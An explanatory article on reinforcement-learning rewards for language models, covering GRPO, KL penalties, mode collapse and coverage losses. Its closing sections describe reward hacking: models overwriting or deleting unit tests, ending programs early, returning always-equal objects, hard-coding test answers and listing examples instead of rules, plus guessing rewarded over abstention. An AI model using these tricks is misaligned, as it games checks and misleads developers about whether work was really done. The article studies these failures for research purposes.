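# Distribution-matching and exact-match rewards in reinforcement learning for language models

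## How reinforcement learning scores a language model's outputs

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text (a token), given the text so far. It writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities one at a time, so one prompt can lead to many outputs. Developers first train the model to predict a large body of existing text, then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, a program gives each output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely.

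For a mathematics question, the model often receives an exact-match reward, which is 1 if its final answer agrees with a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Distribution-matching rewards compare statistics of the model's outputs with a target. These statistics might measure how often the model answers in Spanish, or how closely its stories resemble stories by people. The same training method can use either kind of reward, but the behaviour that scores highest differs.

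### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. In a training step, the policy answers each prompt, such as a competition problem, several times. Each answer is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. The reward program scores every rollout, the training algorithm converts the rewards into advantages, and an optimiser slightly changes the policy's parameters. The next step uses new prompts and the updated policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 steps. Each step had 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, a total of 512 outputs.

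An advantage measures how much better a rollout scored than a baseline. The baseline is there because a raw reward is hard to interpret: an average score may be a triumph on one prompt and a failure on another. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network that predicts future reward and is typically about as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network and uses the group's own average instead. For rollout *i* in a group of *G*, with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage is

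$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one rollout is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. A success therefore gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. If all four rollouts are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

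The update then follows the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*ᵢ the rollout, and π_θ the policy with parameters θ. The gradient term is the change in parameters that would make *y*ᵢ more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a rollout, so when a correct answer follows muddled reasoning, the update makes that reasoning more likely too. The full algorithm also clips the update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value in one step.

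Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived this update for rewards that are only 0 or 1. It equals the average gradient of the correct rollouts minus the average gradient of the incorrect ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The multiplier is therefore largest when the group is evenly split, and a group whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect contributes nothing to the update. This wastes computing time on hard questions. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time and answers it eight times per step, about two groups in three contain no correct answer. The division by the standard deviation also rescales whatever reward is used, which matters when a designer adds two rewards together.

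### The exact-match reward

Written out, the exact-match reward for an output *y* and a reference answer *y*\* is

$$R(y, y^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \equiv y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sign ≡ means "is equivalent to", and most of the practical difficulty is in checking this equivalence. A model's output may run to thousands of words of reasoning, with the answer somewhere near the end. The checking program has to find the answer before it can compare it with the reference, which is why DeepSeek required its model to put the final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The program extracts the answer that follows the reasoning, parses it into a standard string, and accepts it if the string is identical to the reference. Otherwise, it runs a slower test of mathematical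 equivalence.

Such checkers use hand-written equivalence rules, which don't cover every case. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives "3 hours" against "180 minutes" as a hard case, but failures over trivial differences are more common. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four widely used checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and many of the rejections came from details such as a full stop after the answer. One checker also accepted 10,001 when the reference answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand. Each checker therefore only approximates the exact match its designer intends.

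A pass/fail test has the same mathematical form. For a programming task there may be no reference text to compare with, so the reward program runs the code against prepared test cases and returns 1 if it passes them all. For structured data, it may check the output against a schema, which describes the fields that must be present. In each case GRPO receives only a list of zeros and ones, so the arithmetic above applies unchanged. Designers often add to this reward. DeepSeek, for example, also rewarded correct formatting, with the same weight as accuracy.

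The formula does not distinguish one correct output from another. Training on it often leads to mode collapse, in which the policy concentrates its probability on one or a few outputs when many would be acceptable. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that scoring outputs individually cannot reveal this, because the output that the policy keeps repeating scores well on every such measure. The loss of variety can be detected only by comparing many outputs with each other.

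### Distribution-matching rewards

Control over the whole mixture of outputs is useful for several reasons. A model that generates synthetic training data should cover its subject in chosen proportions, and a model that writes stories is of little use if it keeps returning to one plot, even a good one. Some questions have several right answers, and others come with too little information to settle on one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a patient who has fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. A blood count and a urine test are both appropriate tests to order next. Only one diagnosis may be true, but the doctor cannot yet tell whether it is appendicitis or a kidney stone.

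A distribution-matching reward rises as some statistic of the policy's outputs approaches a target distribution or value. The name covers methods that have little in common, so it helps to distinguish them.

The most demanding version matches a distribution over whole outputs. The designer specifies, at least implicitly, a relative probability for every possible text. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) discusses targets such as the original model's distribution, changed only as much as needed for half of its texts to mention women.

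Matching category frequencies is a much looser requirement. *MaD-RL*, a method from Meta (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), sorts each rollout into one of a few categories, for example by the language of the solution, and compares each category's share of the group with a target share. Other rewards score everything else about the text.

Because categories are crude, some methods match text features instead. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the model to turn each text into a long list of numbers. The reward trains the policy to bring the average list for its outputs closer to that of the reference text. If the features are rich enough, matching the averages perfectly would mean matching the whole distribution.

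A learned model can also score how closely an output resembles human writing. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, a discriminator, to tell human outputs from the policy's. The policy receives a higher reward when the discriminator assigns a higher probability that a person wrote the output.

Finally, calibration concerns probabilities that the model states in words. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Puri and colleagues build on a reward that equals the correctness score minus the squared gap between *q* and that score. The squared gap is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when *q* is the true probability that the answer is correct. The reward therefore encourages the model to match its stated confidence to how often its answers are right.

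An example shows how these rewards differ from exact match. A designer wants half of all solutions in English and half in Spanish, and a group of four correct solutions contains three in English and one in Spanish. The exact-match reward is 1 for each, so the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. One of the category rewards that Kulkarni and colleagues test is the target share minus the observed share. It gives each English solution 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and the Spanish one 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25. After GRPO's normalisation, the Spanish solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each English one −0.58. If the same Spanish text were in a group with two other Spanish solutions and one English one, its category reward would fall to −0.25, but its exact-match reward would still be 1.

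An exact-match score depends on a single output, while a distributional score can also depend on the policy's other outputs. GRPO's advantages depend on the group in both cases, but the exact-match rewards used to compute them do not. Korbak and colleagues describe a limit of ordinary reward maximisation, which is that a reward computed from a single text cannot express the requirement that half of all texts have some property. Counting across a group of outputs is one way to overcome this limit.

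Methods differ in how strongly a rollout's score depends on the policy's other outputs. The feature reward of Jelassi and colleagues has an explicit term that lowers a rollout's score when it resembles the other rollouts. With a discriminator, the dependence is indirect, because the discriminator keeps retraining on the policy's recent outputs and learns to detect any pattern that has become too common. The calibration reward scores one answer and its stated confidence at a time. It belongs with the others only because the best confidence to state depends on how often answers of that kind are right.

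### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Matching a distribution requires a measure of how far away it is. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions *P* and *Q* over the same outcomes *z* it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{z} P(z) \log \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and it changes when *P* and *Q* trade places. With the target first it is called forward KL. With the policy first it is reverse KL. Two outcomes, English and Spanish, are enough to show the asymmetry (natural logarithms):

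| Target (English / Spanish) | Policy (English / Spanish) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 90% / 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 50% / 50% | 100% / 0% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 100% / 0% | 90% / 10% | 0.11 | infinite |

As Spanish disappears from the policy, forward KL grows without limit because the target still includes Spanish, while reverse KL levels off at 0.69. In the last row, the policy produces some Spanish although the target gives it zero probability, so forward KL is small and reverse KL is infinite. Textbooks call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, terms that *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the standard literature. A policy that can match its target exactly reaches zero on either measure, so the choice between them matters during training and when an exact match is impossible.

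The choice between forward and reverse KL often depends on which distribution is easier to sample from. Each divergence is an average over its first distribution (the target for forward KL, the policy for reverse KL), so the direct way to estimate it is to sample from that distribution. In ordinary training on existing text, the text itself provides samples from the target, and *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard loss is forward KL plus a constant. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy, which makes reverse KL easier to estimate. Sampling directly from a target over whole outputs is usually intractable, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives this as the reason some distribution-matching methods have stayed with reverse KL even though it tolerates missing modes.

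KL divergence has a second and more routine job. Many recipes subtract a KL penalty from the training objective:

$$\text{expected reward} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The reference model π_ref is usually the policy before reinforcement learning, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. Korbak and colleagues describe how, without such a restraint, a policy rewarded for non-toxic text could degenerate into producing a single nonsensical but non-toxic sequence. PPO normally subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO adds it to the objective as a separate term. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, regard this as a difference only in placement.

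The strength of the KL penalty is a design choice. *DeepSeekMath* set its coefficient, β, to 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration. A KL penalty is a poor substitute for a distributional target because it keeps the policy near the reference model's mixture of outputs, which may be very different from the one the designer wants.

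### Proxy rewards and specification gaming

The reward program computes a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the outcome its designers want. For instance, passing tests can stand in for repairing software well. Damani and colleagues trained a model to fix faulty programs and told it in the prompt not to rewrite everything from scratch. With the tests as its only reward, the model learned to do so anyway. Its patches passed more often than before, but they looked little like the original code.

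Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means scoring well on a proxy through behaviour that its designers did not want. The same researchers produced a more blatant case by deliberately putting a flaw in the checker for an arithmetic task. Training on the checker's verdict alone produced a policy that exploited the flaw. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided one common source of the problem by not using learned reward models (networks that estimate the quality of an output), which it had found vulnerable to hacking in large-scale training. Fixed rules are harder to fool, but a rule that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 is still a flawed proxy. A distributional target is also a proxy. The language reward in the example above requires only that half the solutions be in Spanish, whether or not any of them is correct.

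## Why exact-match rewards narrow a model's answers

An exact-match reward does not depend on how a policy divides its probability among correct outputs. For a single prompt, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] = \sum_{y} \pi(y)\, R(y) = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \pi(y)$$

where π(*y*) is the policy's probability of output *y*. This is simply the total probability of a correct output. It is linear in the policy's probabilities, because each of them appears once with a fixed weight of 0 or 1. If the policy moves ten percentage points from one correct proof to another, its expected reward stays the same. A policy that repeats one correct proof every time earns 1, and so does a policy that spreads its probability over a thousand different ones. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the objective as completely flat over this infinite set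 of perfect policies.

Because the reward is flat, it gives the policy no incentive to keep its answers varied. But a policy could in principle stay varied while its accuracy rises, so the loss of variety has to be explained by how training changes the policy.

### Likelier answers gain more

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a stripped-down policy with one adjustable score per outcome. The policy converts the scores into probabilities, and training raises the expected reward by plain gradient ascent. For any two outcomes *i* and *j*, the ratio of their probabilities then changes at the rate

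$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

where *A* is the outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 40%, another has 20%, and wrong answers share the rest. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the leading answer pulls further ahead although both earn the same reward. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, even with a bonus for exploration.

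Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable under any optimisation algorithm, which is too strong. With a pass/fail reward, the advantage of a correct answer is 1 minus the policy's accuracy, so the lead grows more slowly as accuracy approaches 100%. Huang and colleagues also derived an idealised update without this bias. It maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. This update multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, so the 40% and 20% answers would keep their two-to-one ratio. The bias towards the leading answer therefore comes from the ordinary gradient step used in practical training, not from the reward itself.

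### What the KL penalty aims for

A KL penalty breaks the tie between perfect policies by favouring those closer to the reference model. To see which policy it favours, define the tilted distribution

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

This is the reference model with extra weight on high-reward outputs, and *Z* rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting it into the definition of reverse KL divergence gives

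$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] + \log Z$$

and multiplying by β and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

The left side is the usual penalised objective. On the right, *Z* does not depend on the policy, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the tilted distribution. Exact-match training with a KL penalty is therefore a form of distribution matching. The reference model and β determine its target, even if the designer did not choose that target deliberately.

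With rewards of 0 and 1, tilting multiplies the weight of every correct output by *e*^(1/β) and leaves the wrong ones alone. At DeepSeekMath's setting of β = 0.04, the multiplier is about 72 billion. Even if the reference model were right only once in a million attempts, the tilted distribution would be right more than 99.99% of the time. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on being correct:

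$$\pi_*(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/a & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *a* is the reference model's probability of a correct output. Sampling from the filtered model is like sampling from the reference model repeatedly and discarding wrong answers. If the reference model uses one valid proof twice as often as another, so does the filtered model. The filtered model is the closest to the reference model in KL divergence among all distributions that produce only correct answers. In theory, then, a small β gives perfect accuracy and keeps the reference model's mixture of correct answers.

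The coefficient β is hard to interpret because its effect on accuracy depends on the reference model. A target of 90% accuracy requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and about twice that if it is right half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the target accuracy and calculating β from it.

GRPO follows this objective only approximately. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) showed that GRPO's usual KL term gives a biased gradient, because it ignores how changing the parameters changes which outputs the policy samples. Adding the penalty to the reward as a simple log-ratio avoids the bias, so the choice that Shen and colleagues regard as a matter of placement affects training. When Shah and colleagues trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, the unbiased version did better on mathematics and on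 science questions, which were outside the training subject.

### When the policy cannot reach its target

The theory assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. Dymetman uses an example with five possible outputs to show what can go wrong when it can't. The reference model gives the outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. Those three have a total probability of 0.5, so the filtered model doubles their probabilities and sets the other two to zero.

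The table compares four candidate policies. Validity is the probability of a correct output. Total variation distance is the share of probability that must move to turn a candidate into the filtered model. The last three columns apply the penalised objective to Dymetman's candidates at different values of β.

| Candidate | Probabilities of the five outputs | Validity | Distance from filtered model | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 0.04 | Score, β = 0.01 |
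|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.931 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| Near copy | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.886 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Skewed | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.968 |
| Single answer | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.908 | 0.977 |

The filtered model has the highest score in every column. If it is unavailable, the highest-scoring policy depends on β. The skewed candidate has 0.05 higher validity than the near copy, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.78 larger, so it scores higher than the near copy when 0.78β is less than 0.05, or when β is below about 0.064. At β = 0.01, even the policy that always gives the first output scores higher than both, although that output is the least likely of the three correct ones under the reference model. Reducing β brings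 the theoretical target closer to the filtered model, but it also makes small gains in validity affect the scores of imperfect policies far more than resemblance to that target does.

A language model can easily represent a highly concentrated policy, because memorising one output only requires giving each successive token a high probability. To spread probability correctly over all valid outputs, the model must coordinate its probabilities across every branch of the text. Dymetman tested the effect of this difference on three-token sequences of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. A sequence was correct if its first and last symbols matched, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. He restricted the policy to choose the third symbol based only on the second, so it could not represent the filtered model.

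At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the sequences 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying the previous symbol. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The six correct sequences with a different middle symbol had almost no probability left, although they have about 49% of the probability in the filtered model. At very small β, the policy's distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, while another policy in the same restricted family had a distance of about 0.37. The pattern held for eight random reference models.

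Collapse did improve accuracy in this experiment. The restricted policy with the lowest forward KL divergence from the filtered model was right only 39% of the time, while the collapsed one was almost always right. A designer who needs only one correct answer might well prefer the collapsed policy. It is uncertain how far this result applies to large language models, which can represent far more than this toy policy. But greater capacity may not be enough to prevent collapse. When Dymetman removed the restriction, training at small β still collapsed, because the policy was pushed towards valid answers early on and became concentrated before it could get near the filtered model. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β reduced the problem.

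Methods that train directly toward the filtered model have to replace reverse KL with another divergence. Every ordinary language model gives some probability to wrong outputs, so its reverse KL divergence to the filtered model is infinite. Forward KL remains finite, and some methods for matching whole-output distributions use it.

### Sampling noise reduces variety over time

A model also loses variety through chance during training. Suppose a policy gives each of two equally good answers 50% of the time, and a noisy update moves it to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal probability. Each answer's average probability is still 50%, but the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases. If another random step is equally likely to take the 60/40 policy to 70/30 or 50/50, the average entropy falls again, to 0.652, because the move to 70/30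 lowers entropy by more than the move to 50/50 raises it.

Huang and colleagues call this effect variance accumulation when it repeats. They proved that it occurs in self-distillation, in which a model samples its own outputs and trains on all of them, as if each had earned a reward of 1. The updates average out to zero, but each one depends on which outputs the model sampled. If entropy is concave (curves downwards) along every possible update to the parameters, it falls on average at each step.

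The researchers then gave every output a reward of −1. This penalises common outputs most often, and most steps raised entropy as expected. Occasional steps lowered it sharply, as the theory predicts. The researchers have no equivalent proof for reinforcement learning with real rewards, and their evidence for that case is indirect: methods that reduce the noise in advantages also slowed the loss of entropy. The experiments used small models and a single random seed.

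Falling entropy is not always a sign of lost variety among correct answers. For a policy with accuracy ρ, total entropy *H* splits into three parts:

$$H = h(\rho) + \rho\, H_{\text{correct}} + (1-\rho)\, H_{\text{wrong}}$$

The term *h*(ρ) is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome and is never more than 0.69. In the models Huang and colleagues measured, the entropy of the wrong answers was usually several times that of the correct ones. A policy that becomes more accurate therefore loses total entropy even if the correct answers keep their original proportions relative to one another.

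The proposed remedy, conditional KL regularisation, penalises only changes in the mixture of correct answers. For each correct rollout, the program computes the logarithm of how many times as likely the output is under the current model as under the reference model. It then subtracts the average logarithm for the group's correct rollouts and penalises what remains. If three correct outputs have become 8, 2 and 2 times as likely, the logarithms are 2.08, 0.69 and 0.69. After subtracting the average, the first rollout gets a penalty of 0.92 times the chosen coefficient, and the other two each get a bonus of 0.46 times the coefficient. If all three had become 8 times as likely, there would be no penalty.

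An ordinary KL penalty also discourages that uniform improvement, which limits accuracy. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics, the conditional penalty preserved the mixture of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, but reached higher accuracy.

### Measured losses of coverage

Most measurements of narrowing use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, its pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, training might raise a model's success rate on one problem from 60% to 95% and lower it on another from 2% to zero. Average accuracy, or pass@1, would rise from 31% to 47.5%, while average pass@256 would fall from 99.7% to 50%.

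Pass@*k* counts the problems a policy solves at least once in *k* attempts, so it misses any narrowing among correct answers. A policy that had memorised one correct solution to each problem would score perfectly. Pass@*k* does detect the loss of rare successes. When the policy rarely solves a problem, GRPO seldom gets a correct rollout to learn from. Meanwhile, updates for easier problems change the same parameters and can make success on the harder problem even less likely.

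*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when *k*, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models (the versions before this training) overtook them as *k* grew to tens or hundreds. For a 32-billion-parameter model on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the base model led by about nine percentage points at *k* = 128. Training increased both the number of problems that models solved nearly every time and the number they never solved.

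The usual remedies did not close the gap. Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 32 helped slightly. The gap remained even when the trained model's sampling was as random as the base model's, so reduced randomness is only part of the cause. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. That fits Dymetman's warning that a weak penalty offers little protection, although his analysis does not predict that adding one would make results worse.

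Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found similar losses in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the common name for training on pass/fail checks.) On the MATH-500 benchmark, GRPO raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 77.5% but lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%. On the harder OlympiadBench, a simpler algorithm lowered pass@256 from 78.5% to 68.7%. Much of the loss came late in training. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and Minerva rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after the fifth pass would have kept nearly all the accuracy and more of the coverage.

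### Does the training add abilities?

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what such training can achieve. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes the same view on theoretical grounds, arguing that without outside exploration, training can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model already contains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to the lack of a learning signal, since there is no successful reasoning to reinforce when a problem has no correct rollout.

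Chen and colleagues dispute the inference from falling coverage. They followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some became solvable during ordinary training. A larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, which hid the gains in the total. They argue that most updates cannot improve coverage. If a problem has one success in eight rollouts, its estimated *p* is 1/8 and its pass@256 is already almost exactly 1, so further training on it can only concentrate the policy. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, penalising the wrong answers, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

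The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so a solution is almost never strictly absent. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of looking unsolvable after 256 samples. Raising that rate to one in ten is a large practical gain, but it could be called either a new ability or better access to an old one. Coverage figures do little to settle which description is right. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that pass@256 on school-level problems rose from 94.5% to 96.9% in a 1-billion-parameter model, but they still concluded that the knowledge was there before training. Their evidence came partly from probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, which did not get better at detecting reasoning mistakes as training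 went on.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began directly from a partly pretrained model. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning improved mainly pass@1, possibly because the solutions had already supplied the reasoning that the model would otherwise have discovered.

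"Sharpening", the usual word for the sceptical view, covers two different claims. The first is that training only makes likely outputs more likely. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) tested this by rewarding models for outputs to which the base model gave high probability, regardless of correctness. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way peaked at 63.5% on MATH-500, then collapsed to 19.6% because the reward favoured very short outputs. The same model trained on correctness reached 66.9% and remained stable, so rewarding correctness has an effect that rewarding confidence alone cannot produce. The second claim is that training selects correct outputs from those the base model could already produce, as the filtered model does. This experiment does not settle that claim. Nearly all the evidence on both sides comes from models of 1 to 32 billion parameters,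 so it cannot establish a limit for larger models or much longer training.

### Why guessing pays

A pass/fail reward also favours confident guesses. "I don't know" does not match the reference, so it earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. In GRPO, if seven rollouts in a group of eight abstain and one guesses correctly, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38. If the guess is wrong, all eight rewards are zero and the policy does not change. An update on a group of guesses and abstentions can therefore make guessing more likely, but not less likely.

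A penalty for wrong answers would make abstaining worthwhile when the model is unsure. If a wrong answer earns −*c* and abstaining still earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 1 the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with *c* = 3 when it is more than 75% sure. Rewards based on the model's stated probabilities don't require fixing one threshold in advance.

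When the correct answer is uncertain, an exact-match reward also favours repeating one answer over varying them. Suppose that patients with the same recorded symptoms have appendicitis 60% of the time and a kidney stone 40% of the time. A policy that gives each diagnosis in those proportions matches the reference diagnosis with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while a policy that always says appendicitis matches it with probability 0.60. Because the expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, the best policy puts all its probability on the most likely answer, even though that answer is wrong for 40% of these patients.

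A lucky guess after bad reasoning also gets the full reward. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school-level problems that their trained model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. For two of these problems, none of the correct answers came from valid reasoning.

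## How models exploit exact-match checkers

An exact-match reward depends only on what its checker compares. It does not measure the reasoning behind a mathematical answer or a program's behaviour on inputs outside the test suite. A policy can therefore score well in several ways without doing the task.

Checkers accept some wrong answers, as with 10,001 for 10,000. Test suites for code are especially prone to this error because they cover few inputs. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, warns of a cruder flaw, where the checker treats a program's printed output as proof that it works.

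A right answer can also follow from invalid reasoning, like the lucky guesses that Yue and colleagues found. If the prompt contains the test cases, the policy can fit its output to them. For example, a program that should sort any list might return stored answers for the three lists in the tests. If the policy can run code, it may be able to change the test. Researchers have reported models that overwrite unit tests, delete the statements that check results, or end the program before a test can fail. A subtler method is to return an object that counts as equal to everything, so every comparison succeeds.

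### False acceptances and false rejections

Checkers err in both directions, and the two kinds of error affect training differently. Random errors are the simplest case. Suppose a policy is right with probability *a*, and the checker rejects a right answer with probability *f* and accepts a wrong one with probability *e*, independently each time. The expected reward is

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)e = e + a(1 - e - f)$$

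which rises with accuracy as long as *e* + *f* is less than 1. If both error rates are 10%, raising accuracy by ten percentage points raises the expected reward by eight. Random errors therefore weaken the training signal, but being right still scores highest. One experiment found that training tolerated up to 15% random error with little loss. Another, on school mathematics, found random false rejections more harmful than random false acceptances.

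Most real checkers, however, always give the same output the same verdict. A consistent false rejection, like those in Xin's tests, discourages one way of writing a right answer. The policy can usually adopt a format that the checker accepts, so training tends to reduce these errors, though learning is slower. An error in the reference answer is worse, because changing the format does not help. A consistent false acceptance rewards a particular wrong output every time, so training makes that output more likely. On a hard problem, this may be the only reward the policy receives, and a lone passing rollout gets a large advantage whether it is right or wrong. Replacing the rules with a language model does not solve the problem, since *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* found that model-based checkers were easy to hack.

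In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) put consistent errors into an arithmetic checker. Training slowed down, stalled or collapsed depending on the pattern of errors, and the overall error rate did not predict which of these happened.

### Listing examples instead of finding a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested whether models fit their answers to known cases. They gave models descriptions of several trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a logical rule that explains the labels, such as that a train goes east if it has a red car. The ordinary checker applies the rule to the listed trains and compares the results with the labels. A model can also pass without explaining the labels, by stating that train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east, and so on.

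To tell rules from lists of names, the researchers checked each answer again after renaming every train and car, leaving attributes such as colour unchanged. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because names such as "train 0" no longer exist. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary check but failed the one with new names.

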